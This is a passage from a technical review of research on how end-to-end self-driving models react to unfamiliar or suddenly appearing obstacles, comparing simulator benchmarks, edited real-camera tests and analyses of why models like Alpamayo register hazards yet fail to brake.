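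Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, decision accuracy, which averages how often a model passes cleanly when it can and how often it stops when it should. A model that always stops scores 0.5. Across the parked-car test and two tests of turning left through oncoming traffic, the best learned model reached 0.60. BridgeDrive scored 0.26, although it had one of the higher driving scores.

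Fail2Drive is less affected by this fault. It removes the blockage after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish. It also counts a collision as a failure in the success rate.

### Where the models coped

The models did much better at braking for altered objects. In the animal scenarios, one of 17 simulated animals crosses the road in place of a pedestrian. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD tended to label such an animal as a pedestrian and draw its detection box around the legs. Both models more often misclassified or ignored compact animals, such as pigs and crocodiles.

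This is direct evidence, though only from simulation, that a driving model can treat a new object as the most similar familiar one. The error was harmless with the deer, because a car should respond to a deer as it would to a pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe the tendency but don't give success rates for each species, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Infraction rates overstate some of these failures. When snow, stickers or other textures covered part of a stop sign, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises. The other three models were unaffected. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the car's right of way at junctions. When an ordinary car did so, SimLingo and PlanT had noticeably more collisions, which is more worrying. They had apparently learned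 that only emergency vehicles break the rule.

Overreaction to harmless objects was the mildest problem. SimLingo and PlanT drove about 10% slower on these routes, and the other two kept their speed. PlanT was the most sensitive. It swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line and so risked hitting other traffic. The mailbox was positioned like a cone in CARLA's roadworks.

Bulat and colleagues found a similar split when they placed 14 different objects, including a dog house, a trampoline and a playground slide, half a metre into the lane with about eight metres of free road beside them. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed every object cleanly in every run. TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, stopped and did not pass the vending machine in two of three runs, and did the same with the plastic chair. In a separate test with a vending machine and two waste bins, it failed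 to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane. Unfamiliar appearance alone therefore caused most of the models little trouble when the manoeuvre was easy.

### What the rule-based expert shows

Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a driver that follows hand-written rules. Its success rate barely moved, from 97.0% on the familiar routes to 95.3% on the new ones. One might conclude that rules generalise where learned models don't, but the experiment does not support that. This expert reads exact object positions directly from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules specifically to handle the new scenarios. In the terms of this benchmark, it had seen the exam. (PlanT had exact positions too and lost more than any other model, so good input alone doesn't explain the expert's result.)

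The expert's results show that the routes can be completed, so when a learned model fails on one, the cause is very unlikely to be an impossible route.

The rule-based expert did much worse in a scenario its rules weren't written to handle. Bulat and colleagues moved a vending machine 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane, always leaving a passable corridor at least 2.32 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs.

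So did SimLingo, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which all learned from this family of experts. HiP-AD learned from a different family and passed cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. TransFuser++ also learned from the first family but mostly refused to pass (25 refusals, eight clean passes and three contacts), so it is unclear whether the students inherited the teacher's poor judgement of clearance.

### Newer models

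Scores on Fail2Drive have risen since April. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list results for five newer systems:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on new routes | Relative change | Combined score on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% | 65.6 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% | 65.5 |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% | 74.8 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% | 74.9 |
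| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | 78.3 |

BridgeDrive's combined score of 78.3 is clearly better than the original study's best of 67.5. The newer models drive better in general, but they lose almost the same share of their success on new scenarios, with the five relative drops averaging 22.0%, compared with 22.8% in the original study. Having lidar doesn't distinguish the leading models from the rest, since BevAD uses only cameras and matches TFv6, which has lidar.

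BLUE is the clearest example because it is SimLingo with one addition. SimLingo normally writes a short piece of text before it plans each path. Ling and colleagues found that this text improved driving on 14.5% of routes in Bench2Drive, a standard CARLA benchmark, and made it worse on 23.6%. They trained a small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write anything. On Fail2Drive, this raised success by about four points on both halves of the benchmark, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

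Larger gains have come from adding software around an unchanged driving model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each planned path against a separate detector and a set of rules, and looks for an alternative if the path fails. The system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on Fail2Drive, though the car sometimes got stuck instead of colliding. For these runs, the developers had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles.

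*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds programmed skills to driving models, such as planning a path around an obstacle from its measured size and position. The final version raised BridgeDrive's average success rate across familiar and new routes from 85.0% to 96.5%. But the researchers had revised that version using records of runs on Fail2Drive, so the scenarios were no longer new to the system as a whole. The version before those revisions is a fairer test. It raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.2% to 80.0% and that of AutoMoT, a vision-language-action model, from 64.0% to 82.0%. SimLingo's gain is partly due to better sensing, because the added software uses lidar and SimLingo alone does not.

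### HiDrive, a second benchmark

*HiDrive* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark with 330 routes of about 150 metres and a wider range of road obstacles, including collapsed public facilities and scattered debris. It also covers situations that call for judgement, such as slowing beside a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians. It scores models by multiplying route completion by a legal score and an ethics score, each of which starts at 1 and falls with every violation.

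All ten tested models did badly. The best, KnowVal, reached a driving score of 46.6 out of 100. Some of KnowVal's developers also built the benchmark. SimLingo came second with 42.3, about half of its 85.1 on Bench2Drive. The added ethics score explains little of this drop, since SimLingo averaged 94.8 on it. Most of the drop came from unfinished routes, collisions and traffic violations.

Novel objects may explain much of the fall, but HiDrive's design can't show how much. It has no paired routes, and its published results are broken down by three broad groups of abilities, not by object. Every model had trained on data from Bench2Drive, whereas HiDrive uses a newer version of CARLA with different lighting and textures, so a model could fail because the whole picture looks unfamiliar. The models also often scored higher on the "Hard" and "Thorny" groups than on the "Basic" one. Xia and colleagues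 attribute this to more collisions and deadlocks in the basic tasks, whereas a car that speeds through a puddle still finishes its route.

The scoring rules also have the fault that Bulat and colleagues identified. A car that hits a static obstacle without braking but completes the route keeps 65% of its score, while one that stops at the obstacle halfway along and waits until the scenario times out gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, before any other penalty. HiDrive is reasonable evidence that high scores on older benchmarks overstate how well these models drive, but it adds little to what Fail2Drive shows about new obstacles.

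### How much carries over to real roads

Even within CARLA, a single run is weak evidence. Bulat and colleagues repeated one scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results. Averaging over hundreds of runs can reduce the effect of this variation, but the results for individual scenario classes come from far fewer runs.

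The larger objection is that models learn bad habits from CARLA itself. *LaWanle* (2026), which tests how driving models handle turns, excludes CARLA benchmarks on the grounds that game-engine images and a small number of scripted scenes let a model overfit to the simulator. This is a serious problem for reading Fail2Drive's percentages as predictions about real driving. A model trained on only one design of construction site, with one program doing the driving, can easily learn to change lane whenever it sees cones. That rule would fit recordings from a large fleet less well, because they contain roadworks of many designs. The failure rates for altered obstacles in CARLA are therefore probably higher than they would be for a model trained on varied real driving.

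Other differences work in the opposite direction. Simulated sensors are clean, and the routes are only a few hundred metres long. People also chose the scenarios without weighting them by how often each occurs, so a 22.8% drop can't be converted into crashes per million kilometres.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that adding object labels and similar training signals from a simulated CARLA dataset consistently improved results on two benchmarks made from real driving recordings. This result concerns perception in fairly ordinary scenes and does not show that failures transfer from simulation to real driving in the same way.

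Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results apply directly to real cars. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on the road, but not sufficient. For an individual model, "necessary" is too strong, since a model trained on real images can fail in CARLA because of the graphics alone. The argument is more convincing as a claim about training methods. If imitation in a simple world with perfect sensors produces a model that drives around cones but not around an equally solid object without them, then the method does not by itself teach the idea of an obstacle. Experiments in CARLA cannot show whether much more varied data would teach it. The tests on edited recordings of real streets provide more direct evidence on that question.

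## What do models trained on real roads do when something is put in their path?

Most of the objects in these tests are pedestrians and cars, which researchers edit into recordings of real streets. The models' training data contain many of both, so if a model drives into a pedestrian in these tests, the cause can't be that pedestrians were missing from the data. But the data contain few situations in which a person or a stopped car is directly ahead, one or two seconds away, while the model's own car is still moving normally.

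Three studies from the autumn of 2026 edited real camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian or a car, while *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserted 21 kinds of hazard, some of them much stranger. The "Check-Up" in *Beyond the Leaderboard* instead removed pedestrians from the original images. All three are open-loop tests, so each result concerns one plan made at one moment.

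### Two seconds' warning

Theodoridis and colleagues built ReactBench-AD from 4,273 scenes in which the car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. Of these, 3,228 come from NAVSIM, a public planning benchmark, and 1,045 from a collection of NVIDIA's multi-camera recordings. Each scene has 12 edited versions, with a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car in the car's path 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds ahead. (The crossing pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and reaches that point at the same moment as the car.)

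A plan counts as safe if the car causes no collision in the first four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable surface. The safety gain is the percentage of safe plans with the object in the model's input minus the percentage without it. Both sets of plans are scored with the object in place.

When Alpamayo 1.5 could see a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead in NVIDIA's recordings, 37.99% of its plans were safe, compared with 2.30% when it could not, a gain of 35.69 percentage points. No model did better in any condition.

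The table gives the gains in percentage points with two seconds' warning, the longest in the benchmark. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are VLAs, like the two Alpamayo models, and the other two are WAMs.

| Model | Source of scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.26 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.09 | 2.08 | 5.61 |
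| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.71 | 17.63 | 28.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.36 | 12.33 | 22.43 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.12 | 35.69 | 25.65 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.07 | 15.89 | 25.17 |

Four of the six models gained less than 6 points in every condition. When they still collided, seeing the object cut their average speed at contact by less than 2 km/h, from a baseline of roughly 18–21 km/h. Alpamayo 1.5 cut it by up to 10.25 km/h, which could make a real crash much less severe.

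The two Alpamayo models probably look worse on the NAVSIM scenes than they should. They normally receive frames from four or six cameras every tenth of a second, but here they received frames from only three cameras every half second.

A second measure, the invariance rate, is the percentage of scenes in which adding the object barely changes the model's plan. A scene counts if the plans with and without the object differ by less than a chosen distance, averaged over their corresponding points. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, the rate for AutoVLA's four-second plans was 34.9% for pedestrians walking into the car's path, 19.4% for standing pedestrians and 17.3% for cars.

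Driving models can misjudge whether even a familiar object is moving. When a stationary car was inserted into NVIDIA's recordings, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 more often wrote that it should keep its distance, as it would behind moving traffic. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect a bias from training, in which the vehicle ahead is usually moving.

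### Writing "stop" without planning to stop

Alpamayo's written reasoning was much better when the object was a pedestrian. In the great majority of these scenes, the text changed to an instruction to slow down or stop and named the pedestrian as the reason, but the plan usually did not slow the car enough. The two models recognised a standing pedestrian in the lane about equally often (60% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56% for Alpamayo 2), but Alpamayo 2 slowed down less. By the last half-second of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than it would have been without the pedestrian, and Alpamayo 2 was 7.7 km/h slower.

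Theodoridis and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning text influences the plan. They gave each model the images from one version of a scene and the reasoning text from the other. Seeing the object improved safety more than reading about it did, but when the object was visible, the matching text made the plan somewhat safer. They also replaced the models' text with a fixed order to come to a full stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's rate of collision-free plans by between 6.9 and 15.3 points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half of the scenes. For Alpamayo 2, no fixed text changed the rate by more than 2.6 points.

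In a further experiment on 300 unedited scenes, hiding the text from the part of the model that produces the path moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.89 metres on average and Alpamayo 2's by 0.55 metres. Redrawing the random noise from which the planner starts moved the paths by 0.68 and 0.69 metres. The text therefore affects the path, but only about as much as the random noise does.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, came to a similar conclusion by changing the decisions that models had stated, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the most sensitive of the four models to changes of meaning, the largest remaining effect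 was 19.5% of the camera effect. They also erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match that text.

When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset. The Alpamayo figure may overstate the mismatch, because the published examples are small nudges around obstacles, and a gentle bend in the road can shift the end of a path further than a nudge does. Even so, a sensible explanation from one of these models is poor evidence that the car will brake.

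### Higher scores, weaker reactions

The ReCogDrive and SimWAM developers released a copy of each model from every stage of training, so Theodoridis and colleagues could check when the models lost their reactions. ReCogDrive first learned a range of driving tasks as a vision-language model, then learned to imitate human paths, and was finally trained by reinforcement learning with NAVSIM's driving score as the reward. SimWAM went through only the last two stages. The table compares the NAVSIM score on ordinary scenes with the safety gain at two seconds' warning.

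| Model | Latest training stage | NAVSIM score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | Vision-language tasks | 84.1 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
| ReCogDrive | Imitation | 86.5 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive | Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM | Imitation | 90.3 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM | Reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

The driving score rose and the gain fell at every stage. The gains cover only scenes below 20 km/h, because above that speed they were close to zero at every stage. This pattern is consistent with the earlier calculation for rare hazards, in which a small improvement in ordinary driving can outweigh the loss of a reaction to a hazard.

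The evidence comes from only two models, and ReCogDrive's largest drop may have another cause, since the part that outputs the path also changed between its first two stages. The loss is evidently not permanent, because brief extra training on edited scenes made ReCogDrive brake far more often.

The Check-Up reported a related result for six models: LTF, DiffusionDrive, DiffusionDriveV2, SimLingo, Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA. AutoVLA had the best NAVSIM score on 783 scenes from Singapore, but it came fifth on the 246 of those scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to last. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.09), although six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

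### Collapsed roads and blocked lanes

Luo and colleagues cover a much wider range of hazards. Their 21 kinds include a hidden pedestrian who steps out, a blocked lane, a collapsed road surface and conflicts at junctions, so some hazards may be absent from the models' training data as well as badly placed. They paired each kind with 850 nuScenes scenes, giving 17,850 pairs. A vision-language model kept the 3,446 pairs it judged plausible, and an image-editing model drew the hazards into those scenes. Of the edited scenes, 3,181 passed an automatic review.

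For each scene, Luo and colleagues marked the ground area that the car must not enter. The unsafe rate is the percentage of plans that enter it. A separate clearance score gives a plan 0 if it enters the area and otherwise

min(d / d_safe, 1)

where d is the smallest distance between the car and the area, and d_safe is the required distance. The last column shows how far the plans moved, on average, when the hazard appeared.

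| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score (out of 100) | Average shift of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0 | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6 | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9 | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4 | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5 | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9 | 1.25 m |

Dividing a model's clearance score by the share of its plans that stayed out gives the average fraction of the required distance it kept in those cases. ST-P3 stayed out in 21.9% of scenes and kept 96% of that distance in them. AutoVLA stayed out in 18.1% and kept only 57%, so many of its successes were near misses.

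These unsafe rates are harder to interpret than ReactBench-AD's gains. They don't include the rate for a planner that never saw the hazard, so we can't tell how much the reaction helped. A plan that brakes hard and just touches the marked area counts the same as one that crosses it at full speed. The area's position is also less certain, because Luo and colleagues estimated it from the edited images with a detection network, whereas Theodoridis and colleagues chose the object's position before drawing it.

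The average shifts of 1.25 to 2.20 metres suggest that the planners did not ignore the edits. Without a harmless edit for comparison, it is unclear how much of that movement was a response to the hazard.

The kind of hazard seems to have mattered little. AutoVLA's clearance score was between 9.6 and 12.9 in all six families of hazards, from people who suddenly appear to damaged roads, and Impromptu VLA's was between 17.9 and 20.3. If these planners had learned to respond to pedestrians but not to holes in the road, their scores should differ more between families. A simpler explanation is that the outcome depends mainly on how far ahead each planner's planned path extends, and the Check-Up found direct evidence of this.

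### Taking a real pedestrian away

The Check-Up used an image-filling program to erase one pedestrian from each of the 246 Singapore scenes. Each model then planned with and without the pedestrian. Because the recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, the researchers also repeated the test with false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. Six models, 246 scenes and three speeds make 4,428 cases.

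A model needs to react only if it would otherwise get too close. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person was about to be. A response counted as avoidance if adding the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre on average and increased the average distance from the person by at least half a metre. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. For every model, the median change in distance from the pedestrian was 3 centimetres or less.

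The half-metre requirement for moving the plan is not strict. A car that brakes at a constant rate a falls behind its old plan by ½at² after t seconds, and the average of this over a plan of length T is aT²/6. The plans here last 2.5 seconds, so

a = 6 × 0.5 / 2.5² = 0.48 metres per second squared

is enough. That is very gentle braking, far less than a driver would use for someone in the road.

The false speeds are a more serious weakness. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 receive several past frames, which show a motionless street while the speed input is as high as 29 km/h. Without the false speeds, however, there was one avoidance in 53 cases, also 1.9%.

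On a separate set of nuScenes images, the researchers scored how much safer a plan became when the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the path the human driver took. Collisions depended far more on how far the models planned to drive than on whether the pedestrian was visible. At 8 metres per second, AutoVLA's plans hit the pedestrian in 32.1% of cases with the person visible and 29.8% with the person erased. DiffusionDrive's figures were only 7.6% and 9.2%, mostly because it planned to cover half the distance that a human would and so didn't reach the pedestrian.

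Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 0.01 on this scale but gained 35 points in ReactBench-AD, probably because the tests are set up differently. The 35-point gain comes from recordings that match the cameras the model was mainly trained on, while the Check-Up only approximates those views. The Check-Up also covers 2.5 seconds of the plan instead of four, so later braking isn't counted. The Check-Up's 1.9% is a good reason for caution about using these models at a new site, but it understates what at least one of them can do with familiar cameras.

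### Ignoring the object or reacting erratically

In these studies, the models most often failed by reacting too little. AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM mostly showed almost no reaction to the inserted object. The Alpamayo models slowed for pedestrians, but usually not enough.

Some plans moved the wrong way, though this was less common. In 121 of the Check-Up's cases at the recorded speed, the pedestrian clearly changed the plan. The plan moved away from the person in 43 of these and towards the person in 42. SimLingo, which learned to drive only in the CARLA simulator and not from real images, accounts for 32 of the moves towards the person and 13 of the moves away. The five models trained on real recordings rarely reacted, but when they did, their plans moved away from the person 30 times and towards the person 10 times.

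ReactBench-AD reports a few small effects of the same kind. With a stationary car half a second ahead, ReCogDrive's plans hit the car 1.42 km/h faster when it was visible to the model than when it wasn't. Luo and colleagues also list shifts in an inappropriate direction among the typical failures, but they give examples without counting how often these shifts occur.

When the Check-Up darkened the images to resemble night, the plans of all six models shifted further than when it erased a pedestrian. Erasing the pedestrian had 23% to 47% of the effect of darkening. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because darkening changes every pixel and a careful driver would also adapt to the dark by slowing down. DiffusionDrive, however, planned to go 37% faster.

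None of this rules out erratic driving that a passenger would notice, in which the car brakes, releases the brake and brakes again, because a test of single plans can't detect it.

The models do respond to road users in easier scenes. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) used 691 nuScenes scenes in which a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was on the car's path. On the original images, AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of scenes and those of Qwen-Drive, another VLA, in 2.4%. Guo and Song then covered the road user with simulated dirt on the lens. AutoVLA's collision rate rose to 20.9%, compared with 16.9% when the same dirt covered another part of the image. AutoVLA therefore uses its camera input, at least sometimes. Qwen-Drive slowed down when the dirt hid the road user, as a cautious driver would.

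AutoVLA avoids a collision in 84% of Guo and Song's scenes but in at most 4% of ReactBench-AD's, because the human driver in Guo and Song's scenes had often dealt with the hazard before the test began. The median speed in those scenes was only 1.9 metres per second, and more than a third of the cars had already stopped, so a model that continued at the current speed would do well. In ReactBench-AD, the recorded driver had no reason to brake for the object, because it wasn't there when the drive was recorded.

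In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a small planner they trained on Waymo's collection of unusual scenes. In one published example, editing a green light to red made the planner plan a full stop, and in another, adding a stop sign shortened its path. They also examined which internal signals changed when they edited in a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, and whether strengthening those signals made the planner brake. The correlation between the two was weak (0.17).

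### Objections to the tests

The inserted objects are not perfectly realistic, so a model might ignore them as flaws in the image. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on the edited images, and it found 99.3% of the objects. They are therefore recognisable, though a planner might still treat them differently. For a more convincing check, the researchers took 308 unedited real images with a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead and changed only the speed and past motion given to the model. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plans with a warning of one second or less. At most 1% of their plans were safe at 1.5 seconds, and between 23% and 29% were safe at two seconds.

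The Check-Up avoids this objection almost completely. Its edits remove pedestrians, so the models failed to avoid real people in unedited photographs. A poor edit could still distort the comparison, but the Check-Up estimates that editing flaws account for only 5% to 17% of the measured effect.

Some of the collisions could not have been avoided by anyone. A car moving at speed v that would reach an obstacle in τ seconds has a distance of vτ in which to stop, so it must brake at

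v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

Stopping from 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) for an object two seconds ahead requires a deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. At half a second, the required deceleration is 11.1 metres per second squared, more than the 8 that Theodoridis and colleagues take as the limit for a passenger car on a dry road. They found unavoidable collisions only at half a second, in 22% of the NAVSIM samples and 28% of the NVIDIA samples. Excluding these cases changed no model's gain by more than 0.2 points. A human driver also needs time to react and would fail many of the one-second cases, so the results for 1.5 and two seconds are the fairest.

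A stronger objection is that the tests were open-loop. A real car replans many times per second, so a model that brakes too gently in its first plan could brake harder in the next. The percentages above are therefore rates of bad plans, not crashes. When Cercola and colleagues let Alpamayo 1.5 replan continuously in a simulator reconstructed from real recordings, it still hit a stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes where it had to brake. These studies include no comparable test of the models that reacted least.

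These are research models with public weights. Commercial cars may have more training data, other sensors and a separate emergency-braking system. None of these tests includes such a car, so the results do not give a failure rate for any vehicle that people can buy or hire. But they make it harder to assume that scale alone solves the problem. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 on about 80,000 hours of driving and Alpamayo 2 on 115,000, yet the newer model gained less than half as much from seeing a person standing in the road two seconds ahead.

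## Does the model fail to see the object, or fail to act on it?

A car can drive into an obstacle because its model never registered the obstacle, or because the model registered it but planned a path through it. Training on more photographs of unusual objects might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Cercola and colleagues tried to determine which of these happens in Alpamayo 1.5, which had the largest safety gains in ReactBench-AD but still planned unsafe paths in most scenes. They found that the model usually registers a stationary obstacle but sets its planned speed mainly from the car's recent speed.

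### Three explanations and their tests

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes two networks in Alpamayo 1.5. A vision-language network writes the explanation, and a second network, the action expert, generates the path from the first network's stored internal signals. An unsafe path could therefore have at least three causes.

| Explanation | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is not represented | The visual signals are the same for a blocked road and an empty one | Train a simple decoder to tell the two apart from those signals |
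| The planner cannot produce a stop | The action expert would not brake even with exact knowledge of the obstacle | Supply the obstacle's exact position during path generation |
| The evidence hardly moves the plan | The signals are present and a stop is possible, but the obstacle changes the path too little | Change one input at a time and measure how far the path moves |

Cercola and colleagues call the last case a perception–action binding gap. They define the influence of a hazard as

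influence = D(paths with the hazard, paths without it)

where D measures the difference between two sets of paths, and the car's speed history is the same in both. In practice, they mostly compare how far the car plans to travel.

### A decoder finds the obstacle

Cercola and colleagues tested whether the model represents the hazard by using Fail2Drive's software to build pairs of scenes in CARLA. The scenes in each pair were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. The model generated six 6.4-second paths per scene. A path counted as contact if the area swept by the car overlapped the obstacle, which happened in 58.1% of paths at the first six sites and 65.0% at six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

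The decoder was linear, which means that it multiplies the internal signals by fixed weights and adds them up to get one score. The usual measure of such a decoder is the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = P(score of a random blocked scene > score of a random empty scene)

The decoder scored 0.998, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1, so it would rank the blocked scene higher in 998 of 1,000 such comparisons. Yet every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead ended in contact.

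Information about these obstacles therefore does reach the model's internal representations. This doesn't prove that the action expert uses the same signals as the decoder, and Cercola and colleagues claim only that those signals are available. Not all the contacts at 8 metres count against the planner, because most paths at that distance slowed nearly to a stop, and there wasn't enough room to stop when the obstacle was a car or truck. The contacts at 12 metres are better evidence against the planner, because a later experiment produced a safe stop in all of those scenes.

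General vision-language models show a similar gap outside driving. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three of them on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered the question about what was visible for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged which situation was safe for only 15 to 28.

### Speed history outweighs the cameras

Cercola and colleagues then removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 recorded clips of real driving. Removing the speed history changed the planned travel distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips, which NVIDIA had flagged as unusual for roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic or odd vehicle behaviour, the ratio was about twelve. Replacing the written explanation had the smallest effect. The gap between the speed history and the cameras mostly disappeared for sideways movement, so the cameras matter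 much more for steering than for speed.

The twelvefold ratio probably overstates the problem, because a planner should respond to the car's own speed, as VAD did in the tests. Blanking the cameras should change the planned speed much less in clips where nothing blocks the road.

A similar objection applies to a test on 273 recorded moments with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead. The planned travel distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). However, most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb and the driver had no need to brake, so a careful human's plan would also have depended little on their distance.

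The closed-loop tests are more convincing. Cercola and colleagues used 3D reconstructions of 24 real scenes, placed a stationary vehicle in the lane 40 metres ahead, and let the model replan as it approached. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.3 to 75.0). The model crashed in 13 of the 18 scenes it had driven cleanly without the added vehicle. Braking at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared, gentler than an ordinary stop at a traffic light, would have been enough to avoid a collision.

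Because the inserted vehicle may have looked wrong, the researchers ran a second test in which they inserted nothing and changed only the motion of a car already driving ahead. When that car drove on as recorded, Alpamayo 1.5 never hit it. When the car stopped, the model slowed by only about 2 metres per second compared with its normal run, which led to the 13 collisions mentioned earlier in the 24 scenes where it had to brake. The obstacle therefore has some influence on the model's plan, but not enough to reliably prevent a collision.

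Less detailed tests on other models point the same way. Senna, which outputs decisions in words instead of paths, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often described the vehicle. Changing its speed input did change how often it braked. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed all images from Impromptu VLA's input. Its average open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In closed-loop tests its safety score fell by 14.6%, so the images mattered more there, but the model collided in 76.6% of runs with images and 79.3% without them.

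Removing the speed input evidently does not fix the problem. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a video-based planner that receives no explicit speed. In the same closed-loop scenes, it collided at the same rate as Alpamayo 1.5 and left the road in most runs. The video still shows the car's motion, so VaVAM may use a similar shortcut.

### Adding a hazard term during path generation

To find out whether the action expert can produce a stop, Cercola and colleagues changed how it generates a path without changing any of its weights. The method depends on flow matching, the procedure that turns random noise into a path. In training, the program mixes noise ε with the path a that the human drove:

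z = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished path), and the network learns to predict the direction a − ε. To simplify, suppose a path is one number, the distance travelled. If the noise ε is 4 and the human's path a is 20 metres, the halfway point is 12 and the correct direction is 16. On the road, the network starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly predicts a direction and takes a small step that way until t reaches 1.

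The researchers added a correction to every step:

new x = x + Δt · v − η · ∂E/∂x

The unfinished path is x, the network's predicted direction is v, and E is a penalty that grows as the path comes into conflict with the obstacle. The main part of E depends on a safe stopping distance:

safe distance = d − ℓ − L − b

where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre, ℓ is half its length, L is the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and b is a safety margin. With invented values of 20, 2, 4 and 1 metres, the safe distance is 13 metres. An unfinished path that reaches 20 metres overshoots by 7. If the penalty is the square of the overshoot, its slope is 2 × 7 = 14, and with η = 0.1 the correction shortens the path by 1.4 metres. The network then predicts its next direction from the shortened path, and the process continues.

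Other terms discourage excessive speed, reversing and jerky braking. The strength η starts near zero, peaks halfway through and then falls again. All this adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning step that already takes 2.3 seconds.

With the obstacle's exact position and length, contact fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. At the first six, all the remaining contacts occurred at 8 metres, where there was sometimes no room to stop, and none occurred at 12, 20 or 30 metres. In the closed-loop test with the car that stops, collisions fell from 13 in 24 runs to none.

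Cercola and colleagues conclude that the network can produce a safe stop but that its normal inputs do not trigger one. They are probably right, but this experiment supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because a strong enough penalty would shorten the path of any generator, even one that had never learned to brake. The near-stops the model produced unaided at 8 metres are more direct evidence.

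The guided car was also extremely cautious, with a median gap of 18 metres to the stopped vehicle. The correction was on throughout and used an exact position, which no real car would have.

### Replacing exact geometry with the model's own signals

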